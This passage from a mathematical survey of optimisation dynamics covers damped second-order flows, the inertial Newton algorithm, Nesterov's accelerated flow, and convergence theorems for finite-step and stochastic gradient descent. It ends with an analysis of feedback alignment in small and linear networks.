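In flow notation, F(u, v) = (−v, γv + ∇L(u)). The off-diagonal blocks of F's Jacobian are −I and ∇²L, so the Jacobian is symmetric only where ∇²L = −I, which is impossible at a minimum. If ∇²L has an eigenvalue above γ²/4 at a minimum, the ball oscillates as it settles, and by Bárta's result on spirals, no change of metric makes the flow a gradient flow there.

### Correcting the energy

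Take γ = 1. The energy E = ½‖v‖² + L(u) falls at the rate ‖v‖². When the ball stops for an instant to turn round, v = 0, so

∇E = (∇L, 0) and F = (0, ∇L).

These vectors are perpendicular, so E is not falling even though the velocity is changing. The angle condition therefore fails, and LaSalle's principle shows only that the weights approach the set of critical points.

Haraux and Jendoubi repair the energy by adding a small multiple of the product of gradient and velocity:

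E_ε = ½‖v‖² + L(u) + ε⟨∇L(u), v⟩.

Differentiating along the flow gives

dE_ε/dt = −‖v‖² − ε‖∇L‖² − ε⟨∇L, v⟩ + ε⟨∇²L v, v⟩.

The new term −ε‖∇L‖² makes E_ε fall at turning points. The last two terms can be positive, but they are small. If the Hessian has norm at most M in the region the weights visit, the last term is at most εM‖v‖², and −⟨∇L, v⟩ is at most ½‖∇L‖² + ½‖v‖². For ε ≤ 1/(2M + 1), this leaves

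dE_ε/dt ≤ −(ε/2)S², where S² = ‖v‖² + ‖∇L‖².

‖F‖ and ‖∇E_ε‖ are each at most a constant times S, so the angle condition now holds. For L = ½u² and ε = 1/3, the cosine is always at least about 0.29.

Now let L be analytic and the weights bounded. Subtract a constant from L so that E_ε tends to zero. If E_ε reaches zero, the ball has stopped. Otherwise, Łojasiewicz's inequality for L gives |L|^(1−θ) ≤ ‖∇L‖/c near the limit set. Since E_ε ≤ S² + |L| and S tends to zero, it follows that E_ε^(1−θ) ≤ CS with C = 1 + 1/c, and

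−d/dt E_ε^θ = θE_ε^(θ−1)(−dE_ε/dt) ≥ (θε/2C)S ≥ (θε/2C)‖u'‖.

The remaining path of the weights therefore has length at most 2CE_ε^θ/(θε), and the weights converge to a critical point of L. The guaranteed rates are the same as for gradient flow, exponential for θ = 1/2 and t^(−θ/(1−2θ)) for smaller θ, where θ is the Łojasiewicz exponent of L itself. Momentum can't improve the power of t in general. On x⁴, for example, the weight usually ends up following x' ≈ −4x³, almost exactly as it does under gradient flow.

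The constants can be much worse than for gradient flow. The general length bound contains the factor 1/c, where c is the smallest cosine. At a turning point, the cosine is ε/√(1 + ε²) for any loss. If M = 200, ε is at most 1/401, so 1/c is at least 401.

In *On damped second-order gradient systems* (2014), Bégout, Bolte and Jendoubi extended the theorem from analytic losses to tame losses with continuous second derivatives. For these losses, the weights either converge or grow without bound. They also proved that any function ψ that works in Kurdyka's inequality for the loss works, up to constants, for both E and E_ε. Adding the kinetic energy ½‖v‖² does not weaken the inequality because its exponent is 1/2, and a twice differentiable loss can't have a larger exponent at a critical point unless it is constant nearby. The guaranteed rate therefore depends only on the shape of the loss. Because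 these results assume second derivatives, they don't cover ReLU networks.

### When friction does not stop the ball

Friction alone does not guarantee convergence if the loss is merely smooth. Let f be the smooth loss whose gradient flow circles forever, and define a new loss

L = f − ½‖∇f‖².

If u' = −∇f(u), then u'' = ∇²f∇f. Since ∇L = ∇f − ∇²f∇f, the sum u'' + u' + ∇L is zero, so every gradient trajectory of f is also a momentum trajectory of L. A ball that starts on the spiral with velocity −∇f therefore keeps circling. Haraux and Jendoubi credit this construction to Laurent Véron.

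The strength of the friction at low speed matters too. Suppose that the friction force is proportional to ‖v‖^(1+p), with p > 0, so that it fades faster than the speed. Haraux and Jendoubi then use the correction ε‖∇L‖^p⟨∇L, v⟩ and prove convergence for

p < θ/(1 − θ).

This is their general condition β(1 − θ) < 1 with β = 1 + p. For θ = 1/2, the condition holds for any p below 1, and the distance to the limit is at most a constant times t^(−(1−p)/p).

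With ordinary air resistance (p = 1), a ball in a valley with a flat floor never settles. On the floor, v' = −v², so after a time t the ball has rolled a distance log(1 + v₀t), where v₀ is its initial speed. This distance grows without limit, so the ball always reaches the other side and rolls back. With friction γv, it would roll at most v₀/γ and stop. If the valley walls are parabolas, θ is 1/2, so p = 1 is the smallest value the theorem excludes.

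### The inertial Newton algorithm

Ordinary friction acts equally in all directions, so a ball in a narrow valley can bounce between the steep sides while it rolls slowly along the bottom. Felipe Alvarez, Hedy Attouch and colleagues proposed in 2002 to add friction that depends on the curvature:

u'' + αu' + β∇²L(u)u' + ∇L(u) = 0.

In a direction with curvature λ, the total friction is α + βλ. For α = 0.5, β = 0.1 and λ = 100, the βλ term raises the friction from 0.5 to 10.5, and the oscillations decay like e^(−5.25t) instead of e^(−0.25t).

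Computing the Hessian of a large network is expensive, but ∇²L(u)u' is just the rate of change of the gradient along the path. A second vector ψ, of the same size as u, therefore removes the Hessian from the equations:

u' = −β∇L(u) − (α − 1/β)u − ψ/β,
ψ' = −(α − 1/β)u − ψ/β.

In *An Inertial Newton Algorithm for Deep Learning* (2019), Castera, Bolte and colleagues turned this flow into a training method by taking forward Euler steps and estimating ∇L from small batches of data. Each step needs one gradient, as in gradient descent.

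Their Lyapunov function is

E = 2(1 + αβ)L(u) + ‖(α − 1/β)u + ψ/β‖².

The vector inside the norm is −(u' + β∇L), and a direct calculation gives

dE/dt = −2α‖u'‖² − 2β‖∇L‖².

E decreases even when u' = 0 because its squared term, when expanded, contains the product ⟨∇L, u'⟩. Haraux and Jendoubi had to add this product separately as a correction, but E already includes it.

If αβ > 1, dividing ψ by √(αβ − 1) makes the Jacobian symmetric, so the rescaled flow is an ordinary gradient flow. This is consistent with the absence of oscillations near a minimum, because the friction α + βλ is then at least 2√λ for every curvature λ.

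For ReLU networks, a set of generalised gradients replaces ∇L. Castera and colleagues proved two results, which differ in strength:

| | Flow | Mini-batch algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | piecewise polynomial and similar (semialgebraic) | any tame loss with bounded slopes on bounded regions |
| Main assumption | bounded trajectory | bounded weights, steps that shrink faster than 1/log k but have an infinite sum |
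| Loss value | converges at the rate 1/t | converges |
| Weights | converge to a point at the rate t^(−b) for some unknown b > 0 | every limit point is critical |

In the last row, a point is "critical" if one can choose a generalised gradient for each training example so that these gradients add up to zero. This definition includes some artificial critical points. The theorem for the algorithm also doesn't establish whether the weights settle at one point or drift along a continuum.

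Neither result proves boundedness. The decrease of E keeps the flow bounded if the loss tends to infinity in every direction. But Castera and colleagues note that deep-learning losses generally lack this property, and that even with it the mini-batch version might not stay bounded.

They tested the algorithm on the image datasets MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 50,000 training and 10,000 test images each. They trained a convolutional network with ReLU units and about a million weights, using cross-entropy loss and batches of 32 images. The baselines were stochastic gradient descent (SGD), Adagrad and Adam. For each method they chose the initial step size that most reduced the training loss after 15 epochs, and they repeated every experiment from five random starts.

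The inertial Newton algorithm and Adam reduced the training loss more than SGD and Adagrad. Adam was faster early, but the inertial Newton algorithm reached the best accuracy almost every time, most clearly on CIFAR-100. In this comparison, its step sizes shrank like k^(−1/2). With step sizes that shrank like k^(−1/4), which the theorem also allows, it reduced the training loss faster than Adam.

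The comparison slightly favours the new method because Castera and colleagues tried four pairs (α, β) and compared the one with the lowest training loss against the baselines. All four pairs had αβ ≤ 0.5, so the flow behind these runs was not of the gradient type. The experiments measured loss and accuracy, which can't show whether the weights approached a point.

### How fast curvature-dependent friction can be

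Apidopoulos, Mavrogeorgou and Tsironis (2025), in *Heavy-ball dynamics with Hessian-driven damping for non-convex optimization*, calculated explicit rates for the same flow. They assume a twice differentiable loss, which need not be convex, and a trajectory that converges to a critical point with loss L*. Near this point, the loss must satisfy the inequality with θ = 1/2, in the form ‖∇L‖² ≥ 2μ|L − L*|. For αβ < 1, let

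V = L − L* + ‖u' + β∇L‖²/(2(1 − αβ)).

Then

dV/dt = −α‖u' + β∇L‖²/(1 − αβ) − β‖∇L‖².

If β ≥ α/μ as well, then by the inequality the second term is at most −2α(L − L*). So dV/dt ≤ −2αV, and the loss gap decays at least as fast as e^(−2αt). Both conditions on β can be met for any α below √μ, so the guaranteed rate can be made arbitrarily close to e^(−2√μ t). For gradient flow, the guaranteed rate is only e^(−2μt). When μ = 0.01, these rates are e^(−0.2t) and e^(−0.02t).

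Discretizing the flow can eliminate this gain. On a quadratic loss with curvatures 0.01 and 100, the fast rate requires β close to 10. The friction in the steep direction is then about 1,000, so forward Euler is stable only for step sizes h below about 0.002. The error in the flat direction then shrinks by at most about 0.02% per step, which gradient descent matches with its largest stable learning rate, 0.02.

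Apidopoulos and colleagues also proved that from almost every starting point the flow does not converge to a strict saddle, a critical point where the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue. Earlier results of this kind required critical points to be isolated, but theirs also covers the connected sets of saddles that a network's symmetries can create. The result cannot hold for every starting point, because in the two-weight network a ball released at rest on the line a = −b stays on that line and ends at the saddle.

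### Friction that vanishes

Yurii Nesterov's accelerated gradient method of 1983 uses a momentum coefficient that rises towards 1, roughly as 1 − 3/k at step k. Weijie Su, Stephen Boyd and Emmanuel Candès derived its flow in 2014:

u'' + (3/t)u' + ∇L(u) = 0.

The friction fades with time, so the Lyapunov function depends on time as well. For a convex loss with a minimum at u*, it is

E(t) = t²(L(u) − L(u*)) + ½‖2(u − u*) + tu'‖².

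The derivative of the Lyapunov function is 2t[L(u) − L(u*) − ⟨∇L(u), u − u*⟩]. For a convex loss the bracket is never positive, so the function never increases. If the trajectory starts at rest at u₀, the loss gap is therefore at most 2‖u₀ − u*‖²/t². For a non-convex loss the bracket can be positive, for example at a saddle, where the gradient is zero but the loss is above its minimum.

Even for convex losses, point convergence was hard to prove. Attouch and colleagues proved it for friction α/t with α > 3, but the case α = 3 remained open until October 2025. Jang and Ryu (2025), in *Point Convergence of Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient Method*, settled that case with a proof found with the help of ChatGPT. Boţ, Fadili and Nguyen (2025), in *The Iterates of Nesterov's Accelerated Algorithm Converge in The Critical Regimes*, proved that the discrete method also converges weakly, which in finite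 dimensions is the same as ordinary convergence.

These proofs could not have worked by showing that the path has finite length. Ryu (2026), in *Nesterov Flow May Travel Infinitely Long to Converge to a Minimizer*, gives a convex, differentiable loss in the plane for which the flow converges to the only minimum along an infinitely long path. An internal OpenAI model found all the paper's proofs. Near the minimum, the loss depends only on the distance r, and its slope is 1/log(1/r). Farther out, an extra term on one side gives the moving point some angular momentum. Once the point is close to the minimum, only the flow's friction term changes its angular momentum, which then equals κ/t³ for some constant κ > 0. The sideways speed is therefore κ/(t³r). Since r is at most a constant times (log t)/t², this speed is at least a constant times 1/(t log t). Its integral over all time is infinite,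 so the path is infinitely long.

This loss satisfies Kurdyka's inequality because, near the minimum, some increasing function ψ turns the loss into the distance from the minimum, ψ(L(u)) = ‖u‖, whose gradient has length 1. Gradient flow on the same loss has a path of finite length and reaches the minimum in finite time. So with friction 3/t, Kurdyka's inequality for the loss is not enough to bound the length of the path. The example needs a gradient that changes infinitely fast at the minimum, and Ryu shows that the length is finite for convex quadratic losses.

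For non-convex losses, *Fast convex optimization via inertial systems with asymptotically vanishing viscosity* (2025) combines friction α/t with curvature-dependent friction. If the loss satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, the loss gap eventually decays at least as fast as t^(−2α). This result does not show that the weights converge. On a flat stretch of the loss, their speed is proportional to t^(−α), so if friction is weak (α ≤ 1), they travel infinitely far.

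### Friction that grows

Recent theorems on point convergence for non-convex losses keep the friction away from zero. One variant uses γ + α/t with γ > 0. László (2025), in *Solving nonconvex optimization problems via a second order dynamical system*, instead let the friction grow without limit, and Karapetyants and László (2026), in *Second-order dynamical systems with superlinear convergence rates*, extended this to

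u'' + a(t)u' + b(t)∇L(u) = 0,

where a and b are increasing functions that satisfy certain growth conditions, such as a = a₀t and b = b₀t² with b₀ small enough. They assume that the gradient of L is Lipschitz continuous and that the function L(x) + ½‖x − y‖² of two points x and y satisfies Kurdyka's inequality. Unlike Bégout and colleagues, they need no second derivatives. Bounded trajectories then converge to a critical point. For strongly convex losses, friction proportional to t gives a distance of order e^(−ct²), and exponentially growing friction gives a double exponential.

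These rates come largely from a change of clock. Karapetyants and László point out that if y(s) follows the ordinary heavy-ball equation with friction γ, then x(t) = y(t²) satisfies

x'' + (2γt − 1/t)x' + 4t²∇L(x) = 0.

The two trajectories pass through the same points in the same order. Since the old time s equals t², a decay of e^(−δs) becomes e^(−δt²) in the new time t. But the factor 4t² in front of the gradient forces the steps of a simple algorithm to shrink like 1/t. The algorithm then needs a number of steps proportional to t², and so to s, to reach time t, so the faster rate saves no gradient computations.

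## Finite steps and noisy gradients, 2005–2026

Training software takes steps of finite size and estimates each gradient from a random batch of data. The convergence proofs need little change to handle finite steps, as long as every step lowers the loss by enough. Noisy gradients are harder to handle because the loss rises on many steps, and the weights can follow an infinitely long path even when they converge.

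### The length of a path made of steps

Absil, Mahony and Andrews (2005), in *Convergence of the Iterates of Descent Methods for Analytic Cost Functions*, replaced the angle condition with the inequality

f(u_k) − f(u_{k+1}) ≥ σ‖∇f(u_k)‖·‖u_{k+1} − u_k‖

for some σ > 0. They also require every step that moves the weights to change f, since otherwise the weights could wander among critical points. If f is analytic, the weights then either converge to a single point or grow without bound.

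The proof follows Łojasiewicz's. Write f_k for f(u_k), and suppose the weights have a limit point where f = 0. Near that point, Łojasiewicz's inequality gives

‖u_{k+1} − u_k‖ ≤ (f_k − f_{k+1})/(σc f_k^(1−θ)).

Since z^(θ−1) falls as z grows, (f_k − f_{k+1})/f_k^(1−θ) is at most the integral of z^(θ−1) from f_{k+1} to f_k, which is (f_k^θ − f_{k+1}^θ)/θ. Summing over all later steps cancels everything but the first term:

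total length of the steps from u_k on ≤ f_k^θ/(σcθ).

This is the length bound for flows, with σ in place of the cosine.

If gradient descent uses step size η and the curvature along each step is at most S, each step has length η‖∇f‖ and lowers f by at least η(1 − ηS/2)‖∇f‖², so σ = 1 − ηS/2. At η = 1/S the bound is twice the one for gradient flow, and it tends to infinity as η approaches 2/S. The theorem therefore stops applying once the sharpness reaches 2/η, as it did in the Vision Transformer run of Cohen and colleagues.

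Analyticity matters here as much as it does for flows. On the smooth loss whose gradient flow circles forever, Absil and colleagues pick points on the spiral at equally spaced angles kω. For large enough k, these points satisfy both conditions with σ = (1 − e^(−ω))/4, but if ω/π is irrational, every point on the unit circle is a limit point of the sequence.

The limit need not be a critical point, because the steps can shrink too fast. For example, gradient descent on f(x) = ½x² from x = 1, with step sizes 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, satisfies both conditions, but x tends to ½, where the gradient is ½.

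Attouch, Bolte and Svaiter (2010), in *Convergence of descent methods for semi-algebraic and tame problems*, use conditions that exclude such premature stops:

f(u_{k+1}) + α‖u_{k+1} − u_k‖² ≤ f(u_k) and ‖w_{k+1}‖ ≤ β‖u_{k+1} − u_k‖,

where α and β are positive and w_{k+1} is some generalised gradient of f at u_{k+1}. In the example, the gradient stays near ½ while the steps shrink to zero, so no β works. If f is continuous and satisfies Kurdyka's inequality with a concave function ψ, these conditions imply, near a limit point with f = 0, that

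2‖u_{k+1} − u_k‖ ≤ ‖u_k − u_{k−1}‖ + (β/α)[ψ(f_k) − ψ(f_{k+1})].

Summing this bounds the remaining path by the length of the latest step plus (β/α)ψ(f_k). Every bounded sequence therefore converges to a critical point.

The theorem allows f to have corners, but the usual training rule for ReLU networks can violate its assumptions. On f(x) = |x| with step size 1, a weight that starts at 0.3 alternates forever between 0.3 and −0.7, so the loss rises on every second step. The assumptions suit methods that find each new point by solving a small minimisation problem, such as iterative thresholding for sparse regression, which penalises the number of non-zero coefficients. Earlier proofs for this method restricted the data matrix, but Attouch and colleagues need only bounded iterates.

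### Errors that fade and errors that persist

An error g(t) in the gradient changes the flow to

u' = −∇f(u) + g(t).

Sen-Zhong Huang and Peter Takáč proved in 2001 that bounded solutions of analytic gradient-like systems still converge if such a disturbance fades fast enough. For a gradient flow, one can add an allowance for all future errors to the loss:

E(t) = f(u(t)) + ½∫_t^∞‖g(s)‖²ds.

Then dE/dt = −½‖∇f‖² − ½‖u'‖², so E never increases even when f does. If ‖g‖ shrinks like t^(−p) with p > 1, Łojasiewicz's argument applied to E shows that the path has finite length for every analytic f.

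At p = 1 convergence can fail. The minima of f(u) = (‖u‖² − 1)² form the unit circle. An error of size 1/t that always points along the circle produces the solution

u(t) = (cos log t, sin log t),

which goes around forever.

If the error persists, the weights may never settle, but a Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality limits how far they end from the optimum. Suppose that ‖g‖ ≤ d and ‖∇f‖² ≥ 2μ(f − f*). Then

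d(f − f*)/dt ≤ −‖∇f‖² + d‖∇f‖ ≤ −μ(f − f*) + ½d²,

so the loss gap eventually falls to about d²/(2μ) or less, and the distance to the nearest minimum to about d/μ. For f(x) = ½μx², a constant error d moves the equilibrium by exactly d/μ. The bound does not stop the weights from drifting along a continuum of minima.

Many losses violate the PL inequality, which requires the gradient to grow with the loss. *Small-Disturbance Input-to-State Stability of Perturbed Gradient Flows* (Cui, Jiang and Sontag, 2023) studied gradient flows with errors, such as those from estimating a gradient from data. For the discrete method, *Perturbed Gradient Descent Algorithms are Small-Disturbance Input-to-State Stable* (Cui, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the PL inequality with a nonlinear version and shows that gradient descent still ends in a small neighbourhood of the optimum if the errors are small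 enough.

The function f(x) = √(1 + x²) − 1 shows why the errors must be small. Its slope never reaches 1, so it has no global PL inequality. A constant error of 0.6 moves the equilibrium from 0 to 0.75, but an error of 1 or more pushes x to infinity.

Łojasiewicz inequalities control the loss directly and the weights only indirectly. Oliveira, de Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *On incremental and semi-global exponential stability of gradient flows*, use contraction theory to derive guarantees for the weights themselves.

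### Following the flow through noise

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) updates the weights by

u_{k+1} = u_k − η_k(∇L(u_k) + ξ_k),

where the noise ξ_k has mean zero given everything that happened before. Most theorems assume that the step sizes have an infinite sum and that their squares have a finite sum, as for η_k = k^(−a) with ½ < a ≤ 1. The infinite sum lets the weights travel as far as they need to. If the noise has bounded variance, the finite sum of squares makes the total Σ η_kξ_k converge.

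Each step k counts as an elapsed time η_k, its step size, so t_k is the sum of the step sizes before step k. As t grows, the noise has less effect over any window of fixed length T, and the path of the weights approaches a trajectory of the flow. Michel Benaïm and Morris Hirsch developed this idea into a general theory in the 1990s.

By itself, this approximation shows only that the weights approach a set of equilibria, not that they converge to one of them. For example, the path (cos log t, sin log t) circles forever, but between times t and t + T it turns by an angle of only log(1 + T/t). This angle tends to zero as t grows, so over later windows of length T the path gets closer to a flow at rest on the circle. The approximation bounds the error in each window but not the sum of the errors over infinitely many windows.

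*Stochastic subgradient method converges on tame functions* (Davis, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues, 2018) proved the corresponding theorem for losses with corners. The theorem assumes the step-size conditions above, bounded weights, and a tame loss. On bounded regions, the loss must have bounded slopes and the noise must have bounded variance. Under these assumptions, with probability one, the loss converges and every limit point of the weights is critical, meaning that the Clarke subdifferential of the loss at that point contains zero.

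Their proof rules out endless oscillation of the loss. Let the loss be measured from the lowest value it keeps returning to, and let ε be a small positive level at which there are no critical points. Suppose the loss rises from ε to 2ε infinitely often. Resetting time to zero at the start of each rise and taking a limit gives a flow trajectory that starts at a non-critical point with loss ε. The loss along this trajectory falls below ε within some time. Late in training, the weights follow the trajectory so closely that their loss also falls below ε before reaching 2ε, which contradicts the assumption.

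Davis and colleagues give the loss (1 − relu(x))² as a simple example that earlier theorems did not cover. Every x ≤ 0 is a critical point of this loss, with value 1, so their theorem does not rule out training ending there instead of at the minimum, x = 1. It also does not establish whether the weights converge to one point or keep drifting through a continuum of critical points.

### Convergence to a point despite noise

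Tadić (2009), in *Convergence and Convergence Rate of Stochastic Gradient Search*, proved that if the loss is analytic, then with probability one every SGD run that stays bounded converges to a single critical point. The result doesn't assume isolated minima. Because the loss doesn't always decrease under SGD, Tadić constructs a different, "singular" Lyapunov function for the proof.

The noise that accumulates over a fixed length of time must shrink at least as fast as t^(−r) for some r > 1, the same threshold as for fading errors. To guarantee this for neural networks, Tadić requires the sum of η_k²t_k^(2r) to be finite. If η_k = k^(−a) with a < 1, t_k grows like k^(1−a), and the sum is finite for some r > 1 exactly when a > ¾. If a = 1, t_k grows like log k, and the sum is finite for every r. The application covers two-layer networks with analytic activations and bounded data, and Tadić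 notes that it extends to more layers.

The bound on the distance to the limit shrinks like t^(−q), where q is the smaller of r − 1 and the gradient-flow power θ/(1 − 2θ). This can be very slow in terms of the number of steps, k. For θ = ¼ and a = 0.9, q is ½ and t grows like k^(0.1), so the bound shrinks like k^(−0.05), and halving it takes about a million times as many steps.

Dereich and Kassing (2021), in *Convergence of stochastic gradient descent schemes for Łojasiewicz-landscapes*, lowered the threshold. If the size of the noise grows at most like k^s, they prove point convergence for bounded runs when

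a > ⅔(1 + s) and q > 1/(2a − s − 1),

where q ≥ 2 is now the order of the moments that control the noise, and ½ < a ≤ 1. For noise of constant size, s = 0 and the condition on the steps is a > ⅔. Mini-batches from a finite dataset give bounded noise while the weights stay bounded, so every q is available.

A rough calculation explains the ⅔. Near step k, one unit of time contains about k^a steps, each adding noise of variance about k^(−2a). The total noise therefore has variance about k^(−a) and typical size about k^(−a/2). This size shrinks faster than 1/t, which is about k^(a−1), exactly when a > ⅔.

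Łojasiewicz's argument can't bound the length of the whole path, because the noise at step k adds about k^(−a), and these terms sum to infinity for a ≤ 1. Instead, Dereich and Kassing show that the gradient part of the steps has finite total length, while the noise terms largely cancel and their sum converges. The loss can also fall below its value at the critical points the run was approaching. Late in training it is then unlikely to climb back, and the loss takes only finitely many values at critical points in a bounded region, which limits how often the loss can drop this way. The run may still converge to a saddle point rather than a minimum.

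In *Convergence rate of stochastic gradient descent under Łojasiewicz conditions*, Węgrzyn (2026) allows larger steps by assuming a Łojasiewicz inequality on the whole space, with the loss measured from its minimum value. Like the global PL inequality, this assumption rules out saddles. Under it, a > ½ is enough for noise of constant size, and in the PL case the loss gap shrinks almost as fast as k^(−(2a−1)).

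| Theorem | Loss | Step sizes k^(−a) for bounded noise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davis and colleagues | tame, corners allowed | ½ < a ≤ 1 | bounded runs: loss converges, limit points are critical |
| Tadić | analytic | ¾ < a ≤ 1 | bounded runs: weights converge to a critical point |
| Dereich and Kassing | analytic | ⅔ < a ≤ 1 | bounded runs: weights converge to a critical point |
| Węgrzyn | global Łojasiewicz inequality | ½ < a < 1 | loss converges to its minimum at a known rate |

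Larger samples can also reduce the noise. *A proximal subgradient method for nonconvex stochastic optimization under the Kurdyka-Łojasiewicz condition* (2026) uses averages over n_k samples at step k. The error of these averages is at most of order log(n_k)/√n_k on any bounded region, and the proof uses this to bound the distance from the iterates to a limit point.

### Steps that do not shrink

With a constant step size and constant noise, the weights never settle, even on the simplest loss. For L(u) = ½u², SGD becomes

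u_{k+1} = (1 − η)u_k − ηξ_k.

If the noise terms are independent with variance 1, the variance V of the weight approaches η/(2 − η), the solution of V = (1 − η)²V + η². For η = 0.1, the weight keeps fluctuating around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.23, and the average loss levels off at about 0.026. If u_k converged, then ξ_k = ((1 − η)u_k − u_{k+1})/η would converge too, which is impossible for independent noise with variance 1. A smaller η reduces the fluctuations but does not make the weight converge. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar pattern on ImageNet.

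Along a continuum of minima the gradient is zero, so nothing pulls the weights back when noise moves them. If the loss is flat in some direction and the step size is η = 0.01, gradient noise of variance 1 moves the weights a typical distance of 10 in a million steps, and this distance grows like √k with the number of steps k. With η_k = k^(−0.7), the typical distance never exceeds about 1.8.

A constant step size can work if the noise disappears at the minima. When a network fits every training example exactly, the gradient for each example is zero, so the choice of batch no longer matters. Kassing and Kruse (2026), in *Optimal Asymptotic Rates for (Stochastic) Gradient Descent under the Local PL-Condition*, assume that the variance of the noise is at most ν(L − L*) near a local minimum with value L*. They also assume that L has continuous second derivatives there, curvature at most S and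 a PL inequality with constant μ. If

η < 2/(S + ν/2),

then a run that comes close enough to the minimum converges, with probability as near to one as desired, to a single point at the same level. The squared distance to this point eventually shrinks at each step by a factor arbitrarily close to the larger of

(1 − ημ)² + η²νμ/2 and (1 − ηS)² + η²νS/2.

For μ = 0.1, S = 10 and ν = 20, the theorem allows step sizes up to 0.1. At η = 0.05 the factor is about 0.9925, so the squared distance halves about every 92 steps. An earlier result, which bounds the curvature and the PL constant separately, requires η below about 0.002 in this case. The theorem allows larger steps because, near such a minimum, the minima form a smooth surface, and the curvature at right angles to it is at least μ. The steep and flat directions therefore act almost independently, as they do for a quadratic loss.

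The inequality has to be local for this theorem to cover wide networks. Kassing and Kruse point out that if a loss has continuous second derivatives, tends to infinity in every direction and satisfies a global PL inequality, it has only one minimum.

The assumption of vanishing noise fits large language models poorly. Text is not fully predictable, and a model that sees most of its data only once cannot drive the loss on every example to zero. Their step sizes also do not resemble k^(−a). The learning rate of DeepSeek-V3 (2024) stayed at its peak for 10 trillion of the 14.8 trillion training tokens and then fell about 30-fold in stages, whereas k^(−2/3) falls by a factor of more than 2,000 over 100,000 steps. Large models are also usually trained with Adam or similar rules, which these theorems about SGD do not cover.

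Any finite schedule is compatible with the step-size conditions, because one could continue it with steps of k^(−a). But the theorems would then describe the limit of that hypothetical continuation, not the model that training produced. Other schedules lower the learning rate to zero by a planned final step, and the weights stop wherever they are at that point. Dereich and Kassing note a similar effect for a > 1, where the step sizes have a finite sum. Bounded runs then converge if the noise is small enough, but the limit need not be a critical point.

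## Learning with random feedback weights, 2014–2026

Feedback alignment sends error signals backwards through fixed random weights, so its updates differ from the true gradient even on average, unlike the mini-batch gradients of SGD. Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues proposed the rule as a model of learning in the brain in *Random feedback weights support learning in deep neural networks* (2014). Backpropagation sends errors backwards through the same weights that carried the activity forwards, and no known biological mechanism gives a neuron access to those weights.

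### Three backward passes

In the forward pass, layer ℓ computes z_ℓ = W_ℓh_{ℓ−1} and h_ℓ = φ(z_ℓ), where h₀ is the input and φ the activation function. All three rules below start from the same output error, δ_L = ∂L/∂z_L, and change W_ℓ by −ηδ_ℓh_{ℓ−1}ᵀ. They differ only in the error signal δ_ℓ of the hidden layers:

| Rule | Error signal δ_ℓ |
|---|---|
| Backpropagation | (W_{ℓ+1}ᵀδ_{ℓ+1}) ⊙ φ'(z_ℓ) |
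| Feedback alignment | (B_{ℓ+1}δ_{ℓ+1}) ⊙ φ'(z_ℓ) |
| Direct feedback alignment | (B_ℓδ_L) ⊙ φ'(z_ℓ) |

Here ⊙ denotes entrywise multiplication, and the matrices B_ℓ are random and fixed. The last layer follows its exact gradient in every case. Nøkland's *Direct Feedback Alignment Provides Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2016) introduced the direct version, which lets all layers update at the same time. It proves that a hidden layer's update points downhill if an alignment criterion is positive on average, but notes that this does not prove convergence.

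### Two weights on a parabola

The two-weight network, which maps x to abx, shows most of what can happen. Let the target be 1 for the input 1, and let L = ½(1 − ab)². With a feedback weight of 1, the two flows are

gradient flow: a' = b(1 − ab), b' = a(1 − ab);
feedback alignment: a' = 1 − ab, b' = a(1 − ab).

The off-diagonal entries of the second field's Jacobian are −a and 1 − 2ab. They differ at most points, so feedback alignment is not the gradient flow of any function here.

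Since b' = aa', the quantity K = b − ½a² stays constant, and every trajectory moves along a parabola. Substituting b = ½a² + K gives

a' = 1 − Ka − ½a³.

This is a flow on a line, and the cubic term keeps it bounded, so the weights converge to a point. The loss there is zero, because a' is zero only where ab = 1. Gradient flow started at the saddle a = b = 0 never moves, but the saddle is not an equilibrium of feedback alignment, which converges from there to a ≈ 1.26 and b ≈ 0.79.

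The loss is not a Lyapunov function for this flow, because

dL/dt = −2(b + a²)L,

which is positive where b < −a². From a = −0.4 and b = −2, the loss rises from 0.02 to about 3.5 before it falls to zero. A strict Lyapunov function does exist: E = ½a²b − a⁴/8 − a, which decreases at the rate (1 − ab)².

The formula for dL/dt also determines which points of the hyperbola ab = 1 are stable. Near (−½, −2), b + a² is about −1.75, so a small loss grows like e^(3.5t) and the weights move away from that point. A global minimum can therefore be unstable under feedback alignment, whereas Absil and Kurdyka proved that every local minimum of an analytic loss is stable under gradient flow.

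At (−2, −½), b + a² is 3.5, so this point is stable even though b is negative and the hidden weight a moves in the opposite direction to gradient descent. The output weight's update reduces the error faster than the hidden weight's update increases it. Lillicrap and colleagues call this the "bad" branch of the hyperbola and note that weights starting near zero avoid it. With these values, a trajectory can end on this branch only if K ≤ −3/2.

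### The first proof, for linear networks

Lillicrap and colleagues proved convergence for linear networks with one hidden layer. Let W hold the hidden weights and V the output weights, and let the target be a linear map T. If the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, the error matrix is R = T − VW and the flow is

W' = BR, V' = RWᵀ.

Multiplying the second equation by B gives BV' = W'Wᵀ. Adding the transpose and integrating gives the matrix version of the parabola,

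BV + (BV)ᵀ = WWᵀ + C,

with a constant matrix C. Their Lyapunov function is ‖BR‖², the sum of the squared entries of BR. If C = 0,

d‖BR‖²/dt = −2‖BRWᵀ‖² − ‖WᵀBR‖².

The proof ends with Barbalat's lemma, a relative of LaSalle's principle. The argument can be stated briefly using the limit set, where both terms are zero. If B has linearly independent columns, then RWᵀ = 0 there, so V and WWᵀ are constant, and so is TWᵀ = VWWᵀ. The derivative of TWᵀ, which is TRᵀBᵀ, is therefore zero, so TRᵀ = 0. Then RRᵀ = TRᵀ − VWRᵀ = 0, so the error tends to zero.

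This proof covers cases where the hidden layer has to learn. If there are fewer hidden units than inputs, a random W almost always discards information needed to compute the target, and no choice of V can recover it. But the assumption C = 0 is restrictive, because only weights that start at exactly zero satisfy it for every B. The proof also has a gap. Lillicrap and colleagues infer from the bound on WWᵀ that BV is bounded, but the relation bounds only the symmetric part of BV. This is enough with a single output, because V is then a multiple of Bᵀ, but with several outputs the step needs a further argument.

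Their experiments also included nonlinear networks. On the MNIST digits, a network with 1,000 hidden units reached a mean test error of 2.1% with feedback alignment and 2.4% with backpropagation. The angle between the two rules' updates to the hidden layer started near 90° and shrank during training, which gave the method its name.

### Wide networks and missing alignment

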